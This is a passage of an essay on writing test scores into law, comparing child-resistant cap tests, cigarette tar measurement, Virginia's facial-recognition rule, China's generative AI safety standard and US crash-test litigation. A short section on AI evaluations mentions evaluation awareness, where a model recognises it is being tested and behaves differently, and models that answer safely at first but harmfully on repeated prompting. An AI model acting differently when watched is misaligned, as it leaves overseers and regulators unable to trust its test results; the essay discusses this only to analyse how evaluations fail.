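# Writing performance scores into law: crash tests, emissions cycles, drug trials and AI evaluations

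## What it means to write a score into law

Many products may go on sale only after reaching a specified result in a specified test. Carmakers crash new models into barriers and measure the forces on instrumented dummies. Engine makers run engines through a fixed cycle of speeds and loads and measure the exhaust, and drug companies compare patients on a new medicine with patients on a placebo. In each case a government has tied a legal permission, wholly or partly, to a number. China has done the same for generative AI, and other governments are moving towards it. For AI, the number comes from giving a model a set of tasks and scoring its output.

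A test score can fairly decide a legal right only if the people it binds know beforehand what result they must achieve and can check afterwards that the tester got the result right. Regulators of cars, engines and drugs have been through decades of litigation and revision on both points, whereas regulators of AI have had almost none.

### Performance standards and design standards

A regulator who wants to prevent young children from being poisoned by painkillers can set a design standard or a performance standard. A design standard might require every manufacturer to use a cap of a certain diameter that turns only under a certain downward force. A performance standard might require that when a group of young children try to open the bottle, no more than a set number succeed. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) defines a performance standard as a rule that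 specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the firm.

Performance standards are attractive because they let firms look for the cheapest way to reach the result and switch to a better cap without waiting for anyone to rewrite the rule. American presidents have liked the idea for decades. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes Barack Obama's 2011 order that agencies "must" use such standards whenever feasible. But when the law professor Cary Coglianese reviewed the field again in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he found that the case for them was still largely theoretical and that they fail most readily where nobody can adequately define or measure the performance.

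A performance standard need not contain a number. Coglianese and colleagues compare two rules for plants beside a railway. One requires the railway to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other requires it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. Inspectors can check the second rule with a tape measure and will agree on the result. But distance is a proxy for fire safety, and three feet may be too little on a dry slope. The first rule is closer to the goal, but the railway has to guess how an inspector will interpret it. Writing a score into law means choosing something that can be measured, as the three-foot rule does, and much of the later trouble with such rules arises because meeting the measure doesn't always achieve the goal.

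The workshop's participants also distinguished between measuring a harm and predicting it. A monitor in a smokestack measures the pollution itself. A regulator can't measure a nuclear plant's safety against meltdown that way, because meltdowns are rare and it can't wait for one, so it has to rely on a prediction. A test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon is likewise a way to predict harm.

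### The five parts of a binding score

The United States chose the performance standard for medicine bottles. The rule is a convenient example because it is short and entirely public. The full text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Like any binding score, it has five parts: a quantity measured, a test procedure, a pass mark, a body that does the measuring, and a legal consequence.

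The test measures the share of children aged 42 to 51 months who fail to open the package. A companion test measures the share of adults who can open it and close it again.

The procedure runs to several pages. Testers seat the children in pairs, in a place they know, hand each child a package and say, "Please try to open this for me." After five minutes, the tester shows any child who has not succeeded how the package opens, at normal speed and without exaggerated movements. The children then get five more minutes, and if they have not already tried using their teeth, the tester tells them they may. Nobody may tell them that the test is a game. No more than a fifth of a group may come from one site, and no tester may test more than 30% of a group. Each of these details controls something that could change the score. If testers did not mention teeth, for example, some caps would presumably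 score better without being any safer.

To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of children before the demonstration and 80% over the full ten minutes, and at least 90% of adults must succeed with it. Because the percentages alone do not decide a case, the regulation includes a table for applying them. Testing starts with 50 children. If three or fewer open the package in the first five minutes, it passes that half of the test, and if eleven or more do, it fails. Anything in between requires testing another 50 children, up to a maximum of 200. At 200 children, a package passes with no more than 30 openings, which is exactly the 85% standard. Passing on the first 50 children is harder than that, because the package must keep out at least 94% of them.

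The regulation lets private agencies do the testing and only recommends that makers send summaries of their data to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Coglianese lists the burden of proving compliance as one of the ways performance standards differ. The same 85% requirement demands much more of the maker if it must prove compliance before the first sale than if the government must disprove it afterwards.

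A package that passes the test gains the legal status of "special packaging", which makers must use for certain products. With a few exceptions, these include any product with more than one gram of acetaminophen (paracetamol) per package. Other laws attach a milder consequence to a score, such as a label or a closer review.

A legislature can fix some of these parts and delegate the rest, but fixing the pass mark alone does not determine how hard the test is to pass, because whoever writes the procedure can make a score of 85% easy or impossible to reach.

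### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

No test gives exactly the same number every time. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), from the international standards body ISO, attributes the scatter to the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the surroundings and the passage of time. Repeatability is how closely results agree when these factors stay fixed because the same laboratory repeats the same test on the same item within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the factors vary because different laboratories, with their own staff and machines, run the same test on the same item. Reproducibility is usually the worse of the two. JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines reproducibility more broadly, allowing the laboratories to use different procedures as well. The ISO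 definition is more useful for a legal test, since the law prescribes the procedure and the remaining question is whether two laboratories following it will agree.

Repeatability and reproducibility describe how closely a test's results agree with each other. Validity is how well the test measures the quality or danger the law addresses, and a test can be highly repeatable and reproducible without being valid.

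Cigarette testing shows how a legal test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong quantity. EU law limits the tar a cigarette may give off, as measured by a smoking machine. If one laboratory tested a brand three times and read 9.0, 9.1 and 9.0 milligrams, and another read 9.1, 9.0 and 9.1, the results would be repeatable and reproducible. But manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, while a smoker's fingers and lips cover them. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that when the Dutch public health institute RIVM covered the holes, it measured up to 26 times the official tar limit. That figure is not an average, because a smoker's intake depends on how many holes they block. More laboratories and better machines would have made the readings agree more closely, but the holes would still have been open.

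ISO also uses the term trueness for how close the average result is to an accepted reference value. A chemical method that always fails to extract some of the sulphur in a sample lacks trueness. Trueness is still narrower than validity, because the smoking machine may measure the tar in the smoke it draws with perfect trueness even if smokers inhale a different amount.

The medicine cap also had a less obvious validity problem. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese recounts that regulators at first set a standard for child resistance alone. Makers met it with caps that adults could not open either, and frustrated adults left the bottles open, which put children back at risk. Adding an adult test did not fully solve the problem. Until 1995 the adult panel consisted of 100 people aged 18 to 45. According to the Federal Register (1995), the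 Commission then replaced them, for most packages, with 100 people aged 50 to 70, so that adults would find the packaging easier to use properly. The old panel may well have given consistent results, but it included none of the older people who also had to open the bottles.

### What the law demands of a score

In law, a "valid" test is one that was lawfully adopted, even if it measures poorly. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation and 14 other bodies challenged the cigarette method, and a Rotterdam court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the judges held that the method was valid in this sense and bound the manufacturers.

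The main EU requirement for such a rule is legal certainty. Lexxion's *The Principles of Legal Certainty and Protection of Legitimate Expectations* quotes the courts' usual formula, that rules must be "clear and precise and predictable in their effect", so that those concerned can ascertain their position. But *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* (Diaz Abad, 2023) reproduces a 2019 tax case in which the court accepted that the law may leave technical aspects open as long as taxpayers can foresee what they will owe. By analogy, a statute could probably name a score and leave the test protocol to a technical document, provided that the makers can obtain the document and work out their legal position from it. Because the EU had not printed the cigarette method in its Official Journal, the court held that the method did not bind the public at large.

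US law imposes similar requirements in several ways. Due process, a constitutional guarantee, entitles people to fair procedure before government takes their life, liberty or property. To decide how much procedure is due, courts weigh what people stand to lose, the risk of error and the burden of more safeguards. Fair notice protects people from penalties under a rule whose meaning they could not have known, and agencies have lost cases because a manufacturer could not have worked out the test from the published text. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts check that an agency considered the evidence and explained its choice rationally, but not whether they would have preferred 80% to 85%. Individual statutes can add further requirements. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a car-safety rule in a case brought by Chrysler, because the statute called for objective standards and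 the crash dummy was specified too loosely.

A manufacturer can challenge either the rule or a single test result. A cap maker challenging the rule might argue that 85% has no basis in the evidence, or that the panel should include two-year-olds. The court considers the evidence the agency had when it decided, and the time limit is often short (sixty days under the US Clean Air Act). If the maker wins, the court strikes down the rule or sends it back to the agency, which affects every maker. A maker challenging a result accepts the rule but might argue that one tester handled half the children, or told them the test was a game. That case depends on the laboratory's records, and a win helps only one product. The maker can bring it only if the procedure is detailed enough for a tester to violate and someone recorded what happened. The Commission's recommended report format for the cap test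 includes the share of packages each tester handled, which is what this maker would need.

### How an AI evaluation produces a score

An AI evaluation gives a model tasks under set conditions and turns its outputs into a score. The models are mostly language models, which are programs that produce text in response to a written instruction called a prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps for outside testers. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

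Testers begin with a task set, such as GSM8K, a well-known collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates what GSM8K is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (answering the problems) and the metric (whether the answer matches the key exactly). Lawmakers would be interested in the reasoning, or more likely in some danger, but the score comes from answers to the word problems.

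Elicitation comes next. It covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that testers use to draw out what the model can do. More computation before answering generally raises the score. Better prompting usually does too, so the guide tells testers to refine their prompts on one portion of the tasks and report results only from another that they have not looked at. The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose. A tester who wants to know how a customer-service bot behaves should imitate ordinary use, while one who wants to know the worst a model could do should push it as hard as someone determined to misuse it would.

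The model then produces its outputs, which are not fully repeatable. Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, but outputs still vary, partly because of how the company running the model batches requests together. Results can also be hard to reproduce because different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different abilities, so two laboratories that believe they are testing the same item may not be.

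A grader decides whether each output counts as a success, so it is part of the measuring instrument, like the dummy in a crash test. For GSM8K, a simple program can compare each answer with the answer key. For an essay or a piece of advice, testers increasingly use another language model with a written marking scheme, and the guide calls for checking that model's marks against human judgements on a sample.

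Finally, testers aggregate the marks into one figure, and their choice of method can affect the result more than anything else. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on any attempt at a task, and it makes five independent attempts at each task. Averaged over all attempts, it scores 30%. If a task counts as solved only when at least three of the five attempts succeed, it scores about 16%. If one success in five is enough, it scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With a pass mark of 50%, the same outputs would pass under the third method and fail under the other two. For a dangerous ability, 83% may be the relevant figure, because someone misusing the model needs only one success if they can recognise it.

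Validity is the weakest point. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 published language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample stops at 2024 and consists of academic work not written for regulators. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but I would not expect a better sample to reverse the findings.

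 Even a generous correction would leave a large share of benchmarks with no argument for their own relevance.

Some of what regulators most want to know has no public test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as the problem that comes first, and cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which not one covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a model may win approval on a test that is saturated (so easy that strong models all score near the top) or contaminated (already present in the model's training data), and then carry risks the score does not reflect. Saturation seems the lesser worry for a pass mark, because every product on sale is meant to meet it, just as every bottle on the shelf passes the cap test. That reasoning does not excuse contamination or evaluation awareness, a model's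 recognition that it may be under test, which can change how it behaves.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Its guidance is voluntary. The International Network's guide, which builds on that draft, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It therefore gives legislators a good account of how to produce a score, but no guidance on what score should be enough, who should have the authority to measure it, or what should happen to a model that falls short.

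## AI test scores that laws and standards already use

Virginia and China have set numerical pass marks for AI systems. From 2022 until July 2026, police in Virginia could use facial recognition software only if it had recognised at least 98% of matching faces in a federal test. China's national standard for generative AI, in force since 1 November 2025, calls for at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed kinds of harmful content. Both pass marks apply to a system's test results, whereas the EU AI Act's compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used to train a model.

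### Virginia's 98% rule

Facial recognition software scores how alike two faces are. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local and campus police from buying or deploying the software unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to the legislative tracker VPAP (2021). The ban did not cover the State Police, who had a system for comparing an unknown face with a database of mug shots. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that when legislators debated lifting the ban a year later, the delegate Marcia Price argued against it by citing the case of Robert Williams. Police in Detroit had arrested Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to grainy footage of a theft from a watch shop.

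In 2022 the Virginia General Assembly passed *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which let police use the software for fourteen purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a body, if the algorithm met two conditions. It had to reach at least 98% true positives on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which the standards agency NIST runs and has since renamed. It also had to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

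Virginia's Division of Purchases and Supply decided which algorithms qualified, and approved vendors had to submit new NIST results every year. A vendor that fell short lost its police customers in Virginia but could still sell to anyone else, so the score was more a condition of government purchasing than a licence to trade.

Virginia's legislature evidently did not want police to rely too heavily on an approved algorithm. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, police could not cite a match in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. The State Police had to write a model policy requiring a second examiner to confirm the software's initial findings. An operator who ran a search for an unauthorised purpose committed a misdemeanour.

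### Why a true-positive rate means little alone

A true-positive rate measures how often the software finds a match when there is one to find. It does not measure how often the software confuses two different people, as it did in Williams's case with the person in the footage and the person on the licence.

False matches and misses trade off against each other. The software reports a match when the likeness score reaches a threshold, which the operator can change. In its analysis of demographic effects, NIST notes that raising the threshold pushes the rate of false matches towards zero and the rate of misses towards 100%. Lowering it does the reverse. With a low enough threshold, the software would match any two faces. It would then achieve 100% true positives and meet the number in Virginia's statute, but its matches would not help a detective identify anyone.

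How much this matters depends on which NIST test the vendor relies on. In one-to-one matching, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as an automated passport gate does. NIST fixes the false match rate, by default at one in a million, and reports how many true pairs the software misses at that setting. A 98% score from this test therefore comes with a strict limit on false matches, even though the statute doesn't set one. The pass mark is not especially hard to reach. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's algorithm, whose best placing was 112th among more than 350, missed 1.08% of true pairs of border photographs, which gives it a true-positive rate of 98.92%.

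But detectives mostly need one-to-many matching, in which the software searches a whole database for an unknown face. Even a tiny chance of a false match in each comparison adds up over a search. If the software compared the face separately with each of a million photographs, and each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search would produce about one false match on average.

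NIST (2021) describes one-to-many results with two settings, the number of candidates examined (R) and the similarity threshold (T). For "identification", T is above zero, and the software should return nobody if no face is similar enough. For "investigation", T is zero, so the software returns its closest candidates however poor the likeness, and a person looks through them.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of zero with software that just reaches 98%, and look only at the top candidate. If the person they are looking for is in the database in 500 of the searches, the software ranks that person first in 490 of those and someone else first in 10. In the other 500 searches the top candidate is always wrong because the right person is not in the database, so the police end up with 490 right names and 510 wrong ones.

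That may be tolerable if officers treat each name as a lead and an examiner then carefully compares the two faces. The safeguard would be the examiner's comparison, which NIST's test does not measure.

### What the purchasing division added

The statute left open how many datasets an algorithm had to pass, at what threshold, and how much variation between groups was "minimal". The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025), a directive its purchasing division sent to police chiefs on 30 June 2025, settled the first two questions. Every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five datasets in the one-to-one test or on at least three in the one-to-many test, although the statute had required only one dataset.

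The directive used one-to-many results at "R=1, T=0", which means the right person must come first in the list and there is no threshold. This is the setting in the example above, so an algorithm could qualify by this route without any limit on false matches. An algorithm that qualified on one-to-one results had met NIST's limit, but most detectives would use it for a different task. The directive did not tie either route to a particular use. It told police to look for the best algorithm for their own purposes, and said that fair outcomes also depend on trained examiners and sound investigation.

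It also did not identify which datasets were "relevant to the application", and that choice could change how useful a score of 98% is. For its demographic study, NIST used mug shots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings. The first three sets largely comply with photographic standards. An algorithm could do very well on them and still do badly on footage from a shop camera, which is what the Detroit investigators had.

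The division put no number on "minimal performance variations" either. The phrase is also ambiguous, because "performance" could mean the rate of misses or the rate of false matches, and an algorithm can have similar rates for two groups on one measure and very different rates on the other. A vendor whose algorithm missed 1% of one group and 1.8% of another could not have learned from the statute or the directive whether it complied. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, simplifies the rule to 98% true positives "across all demographic groups". That standard would have been clearer and often stricter, but the legislature enacted two separate conditions and attached the 98% only to the first.

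The directive approved algorithms by version, listing cogent-007 and cogent-008 for example, and told each police force to confirm with its vendor that it was running the version that had passed. Without that check, a vendor could test one product and deliver another. A force that wanted to use an unlisted algorithm could ask the division in writing for a review. The directive did not describe a way for vendors to request a review, or a hearing or deadline for anyone.

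### A rule that expired unused

Virginia's police hardly used the permission. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) was supposed to analyse the usage data that departments published, but found that none had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed 199 departments and got 154 usable replies, in which three departments said they had used the software. Two had withheld the data to protect current investigations, which the law allowed, and the third had not known it had to report.

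The most common reasons for not using the software were lack of money, lack of staff, never having considered it and not expecting it to be useful. Fewer departments cited the difficulty of complying with the state's policy and reporting rules. None of these reasons suggests that the 98% mark itself kept police from using the software. The State Police had a system and gave it up in March 2024, and the Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* records no searches that year. With so little use, the unclear parts of the rule had little chance to cause a court dispute.

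The 2022 act was set to expire on 1 July 2026, and the legislature did not extend it. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has returned to the 2021 text, which bans buying or deploying the technology without express authority and contains no score. The same should be true for local police, since the 2022 act amended their section in the same way. The State Police section was new in 2022, so it lapsed, and the 2021 ban never applied to them.

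No replacement has followed. VPAP's *HB1170* (2026) records that a bill requiring a model policy for police use of AI, including biometric identification, died in committee in February 2026 by 21 votes to 1. VPAP's *HB1261* (2026) shows that the committee carried a second bill over to the next session. That bill covered police use of machine learning and surveillance technology, among other things. The Virginia General Assembly did pass *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), but it only orders a study of whether independent organisations could assess AI models against safety standards.

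### China's three question banks

China's standard is far more detailed. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) covers generative AI services offered to the public and is aimed mainly at those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Government research institutes, universities and companies that it would apply to, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

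The standard's main measure is the "qualified rate", the share of sampled outputs that contain none of 31 safety risks, which must be at least 90%. The risks fall into five groups. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and failure to help the user, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not name helping someone build a biological weapon or evading human control, so a foreign regulator could learn little from a pass about the dangers that dominate Western debate on advanced models.

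Appendix B explains how to run the test. It calls for three banks of questions.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Result expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that probe for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of outputs free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

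Together, the second and third banks avoid the gap in Virginia's statute. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second bank, and probably on the first, since a refusal seldom contains anything harmful. But it would fail the third, where it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions. The third bank has to cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age and health. A nervous provider might prefer its model to keep quiet on these subjects, but the test penalises that. The provider of a specialised model can leave out subjects outside the model's field, but must then add them to the bank of questions the model should refuse.

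The standard also sets numerical limits for training data. A provider may not collect from a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must pass human checks, and at least 98% of a larger sample must pass automated ones.

### How much the number fixes

The appendix sets the size of each bank but contains no questions. Whoever runs the assessment writes them, so a provider assessing its own service writes its own test. The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The provider can spread the remaining 870 as it likes, including on subjects it knows its model handles well.

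The single average can also hide a complete failure in one area. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, a model could get all 50 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question on three risks with 50 questions each and still score 92.5%, if it made no other mistakes. Separate pass marks for each risk would prevent this, but the standard has none. Since the test uses only a sample, a model whose true rate is close to 90% may also pass or fail by chance.

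Assessors must update all three banks at least once a month, which helps the tests keep up with changing topics and slang and with the new ways users find to draw out forbidden content. But a model's March and April scores may come from different questions, and two providers that both report 93% may have taken different tests. The standard therefore doesn't secure reproducibility, as the term is used in laboratory measurement.

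The monthly update gives some protection against contamination, but one of the training measures the standard suggests works against that protection. The measure is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. The standard does not require providers to keep this bank separate from the one used for assessment, although the International Network's guide includes a similar precaution.

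Human graders check the outputs from one sample, and software checks those from another using keyword lists and classification models, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. Both results have to reach 90%. Using both methods is sensible because keyword lists miss harmful answers that use harmless words, and people get tired and disagree. But the assessors write both the questions and the marking rules, and some of the 31 risks leave a great deal to the grader's judgment. Four are catch-alls, such as "other commercial violations", and two careful people could easily disagree on whether an answer about a food-safety scandal harms the national image.

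The standard is clearer about what to test. It defines model-generated content as what the model itself produces before any further processing, so a provider should not be able to improve a bad model's score by blocking its answers with a filter. It does not specify the rest of the procedure for eliciting answers, such as how many times to ask each question or whether to try to persuade the model over several turns. A model that answers safely the first time but harmfully the fifth could therefore get full marks.

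### What legal force the Chinese standard has

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. The 90% mark is in the main text, in a clause worded as a requirement. The 95% and 5% marks for refusals appear only in Appendix B, which is "for reference". Under the corresponding clause in the main text, providers are to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

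The standard is formally voluntary, but another rule gives providers that want to file with the authorities a strong reason to meet its numbers. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the government issued in 2023, require services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. They also allow officials to order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, and under its scope clause regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference.

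It is harder to establish how strictly officials hold providers to them. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call it "unclear how enforceable" the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. The standard sets no penalty for a score of 89%. It also doesn't entitle a provider with 93% to file, so an official who asked the model a few questions and disliked the answers could refuse the filing without contradicting the standard.

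The standard gives a provider in that position no procedure for a retest, a second laboratory, written reasons or an appeal. The complaints channels it requires are for users and the public to complain about the service. The provider would have to rely on China's general administrative law, which allows people to seek review of some official decisions from a higher authority or a court, and it might first have to show that a refused filing is such a decision. It would also have trouble arguing that the tester broke the rules. If the provider ran the test with its own questions and marking scheme, and the official relied on different questions, the two results could differ even if both sides followed Appendix B.

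### Error rates at the EU border and bias figures in New York

The EU addressed both kinds of matching error from the start when it legislated for its Entry/Exit System, a database of the faces and fingerprints of short-stay travellers from outside the EU. The 2017 regulation that created the system requires the European Commission to set required rates for false positives, false negatives and failed enrolments, so a supplier can't lower one error rate by letting another rise. Under the same regulation, the Commission adopted Implementing Decision 2019/329, which sets specifications for the quality, resolution and use of fingerprints and facial images. These requirements apply to a system that public authorities run, so if the matching software fell short, the EU would have a dispute with its contractor, but the contractor could still sell the software elsewhere.

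New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools measured for bias, but it sets no passing score. An independent auditor must examine a tool no more than a year before an employer uses it to screen candidates, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool puts forward 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

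US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but New York City's Local Law 144 does not make 0.8 a pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The city can fine the employer for skipping the audit or failing to publish the results, but a rejected candidate must use ordinary discrimination law to challenge the result itself. The employer's obligations under Local Law 144 are the same at 0.79 and 0.81, so a small measurement error matters much less to the employer than to a provider in China with a score just under 90%.

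## Crash tests: when a measuring instrument is objective enough

An American carmaker whose cars miss a federal safety score, even narrowly, may have to recall them at its own expense. Carmakers have therefore challenged the government's measuring instruments as well as its pass marks, and their lawsuits show what US courts expect of an instrument used to decide a legal question.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires each federal safety standard for cars to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and "be stated in objective ...". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but does not approve cars before they go on sale. Each maker certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards. In 1972, a maker faced a penalty of up to $1,000 for each car that did not comply, capped at $400,000, and a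 court could stop it from selling the model.

Under this arrangement, a maker has to predict a result that someone else will get later. If its own crash test gives a chest reading of 55 and the limit is 60, it needs some assurance that NHTSA won't get 65 from the same model. The House committee that reported the bill wanted measurement to settle whether a car complied, "without recourse to any subjective determination".

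### The airbag standard and its dummy

The leading definition of "objective" comes from *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a ruling on Standard 208 by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. The standard began in 1967 as a rule on fitting seat belts. By March 1971, NHTSA had turned it into a rule on passive protection, which works without the occupant doing anything and in practice meant airbags.

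From 15 August 1975, every new car would have to protect its occupants in 30 mph crashes into a fixed barrier, both head-on and at an angle, as well as in a side impact and a rollover. Instruments inside a dummy would supply the scores. Chest deceleration could not exceed 60 g (sixty times the acceleration of gravity) except in very brief peaks. The load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and a calculated index of head injury could not exceed 1,000.

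Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of importers challenged the standard and lost on most points, but they won their challenge to the test dummy. The court held that NHTSA may require technology that carmakers have not yet developed. It also left the choice between airbags and belts to the agency, which had evidence that no more than about 5% of people wore a lap and shoulder belt together.

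NHTSA had adopted the engineering society SAE's Recommended Practice J963, which described a test dummy in fairly general terms, rather than designing its own dummy. The court found fault with its specifications for the neck, chest and head. The neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, and its stiffness changed the forces on the head. The procedure for checking how the chest gave way under load was so loose that two dummies could both satisfy J963 and record very different peak decelerations. The head had to be "geometrically similar" to a human one and have a pliable covering, but J963 did not specify the covering's thickness or how it should respond to an impact.

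A maker could therefore pass the test with one lawful dummy and fail when NHTSA used another. An SAE subcommittee had warned that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, pointed out that anyone who wanted a dummy would have to hire an engineer to finish the design.

The court's definition of "objective" has three parts. A test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". A rational test procedure must be able to show decisively whether the product complies. Compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The court took this wording from the Center for Auto Safety, which had criticised the dummy during the rulemaking but warned the judges not to strike down the standard because of it.

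In a footnote, the majority accepted that simple visual observation is objective where there is no room for disagreement about the result. Without this exception, the demand for instruments would rule out having a person watch whether a dummy's arm leaves the car during a rollover.

### The promise to excuse dummy differences

NHTSA conceded that J963 did not fully define the dummy and promised carmakers better specifications later. Until then, it would disregard a failing result from its own test if the carmaker's properly conducted test showed that the car complied and the difference came from the dummies.

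The court called this second promise "illusory". The maker would have depended on an investigation by NHTSA, the agency accusing it. NHTSA would have had to judge whether the maker had run its test properly, whether the maker's dummy met the specification, and whether the dummies explained the gap. That last judgement could be very difficult. If one car scored 900 on the head index and another of the same model scored 1,100, the difference could come from the dummies or the cars.

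The judges dismissed the promise of better specifications even more quickly. They thought it obvious that nobody can develop an effective restraint without a device that measures restraints consistently.

The court struck out only the paragraph that specified the dummy. It told NHTSA to write a specification that would give comparable results at different testing agencies, and to put off the passive-restraint deadline until a reasonable time after it had done so. The makers had also argued that the dummy predicted human injury poorly, but the court did not rule on that argument, so *Chrysler* addresses repeatability and reproducibility and leaves validity open.

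### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller would have upheld the standard, including the test dummy. He pointed out that the 1966 act mentions safety standards and methods of testing for compliance separately, and applies the word "objective" only to the standards. In his view, a standard was objective if it was measurable, as a limit of 60 g on chest acceleration plainly is.

He also saw no reason why NHTSA could not make carmakers help develop a better dummy, since the majority accepted that it could make them develop an airbag. In his view, the agency only had to give them the complete test specification a reasonable time before the standard took effect. He thought it was backwards to require a finished test any earlier, because engineers improve test equipment as new products call for it. He objected that the ruling would indefinitely delay a device that promised to save lives.

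Miller's argument about timing is strong, since the deadline for full passive protection was nearly three years away. His definition of "objective" is weaker. A limit of 60 g is measurable, but if two lawful dummies read 55 and 65 in identical crashes, the maker's liability depends on which one the agency owns. The majority's concern about development also has some force, because a maker still designing its airbag needs a consistent dummy long before the deadline.

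### How NHTSA repaired the instrument

Striking out the dummy left the rules incomplete for cars built from August 1973. NHTSA allowed makers of these cars to fit seat belts with an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. But the belts for the driver and the right front passenger had to meet the injury limits, which depended on the dummy.

In the Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), both sides agreed that those limits were no longer valid. Ford wanted the court to send the whole interlock rule back to the agency. NHTSA replied that the belts could instead meet Standard 209, an older rule that covers the webbing's width, breaking strength and resistance to micro-organisms. The court agreed with NHTSA, openly citing pragmatic reasons. The interlock requirement survived because an older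 test was available. A statute that makes an AI score decisive could likewise name a fallback in case a court rejects the test.

NHTSA issued a much more detailed dummy specification in 1973 and put it in a new section of the federal regulations, Part 572 of Title 49. *The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, who all worked at the agency, explains how NHTSA has since decided whether a dummy is fit for legal use. The agency starts with engineering drawings of every part, which must be free of patent claims and other restrictions so that anyone can use them. Staff then buy several dummies, from each manufacturer if there is more than one, take them apart and compare the pieces with the drawings. Two manufacturers' dummies of a ten-year-old child weighed 77.15 and 78.08 pounds, both within the specification of 77.61 pounds plus or minus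 2.

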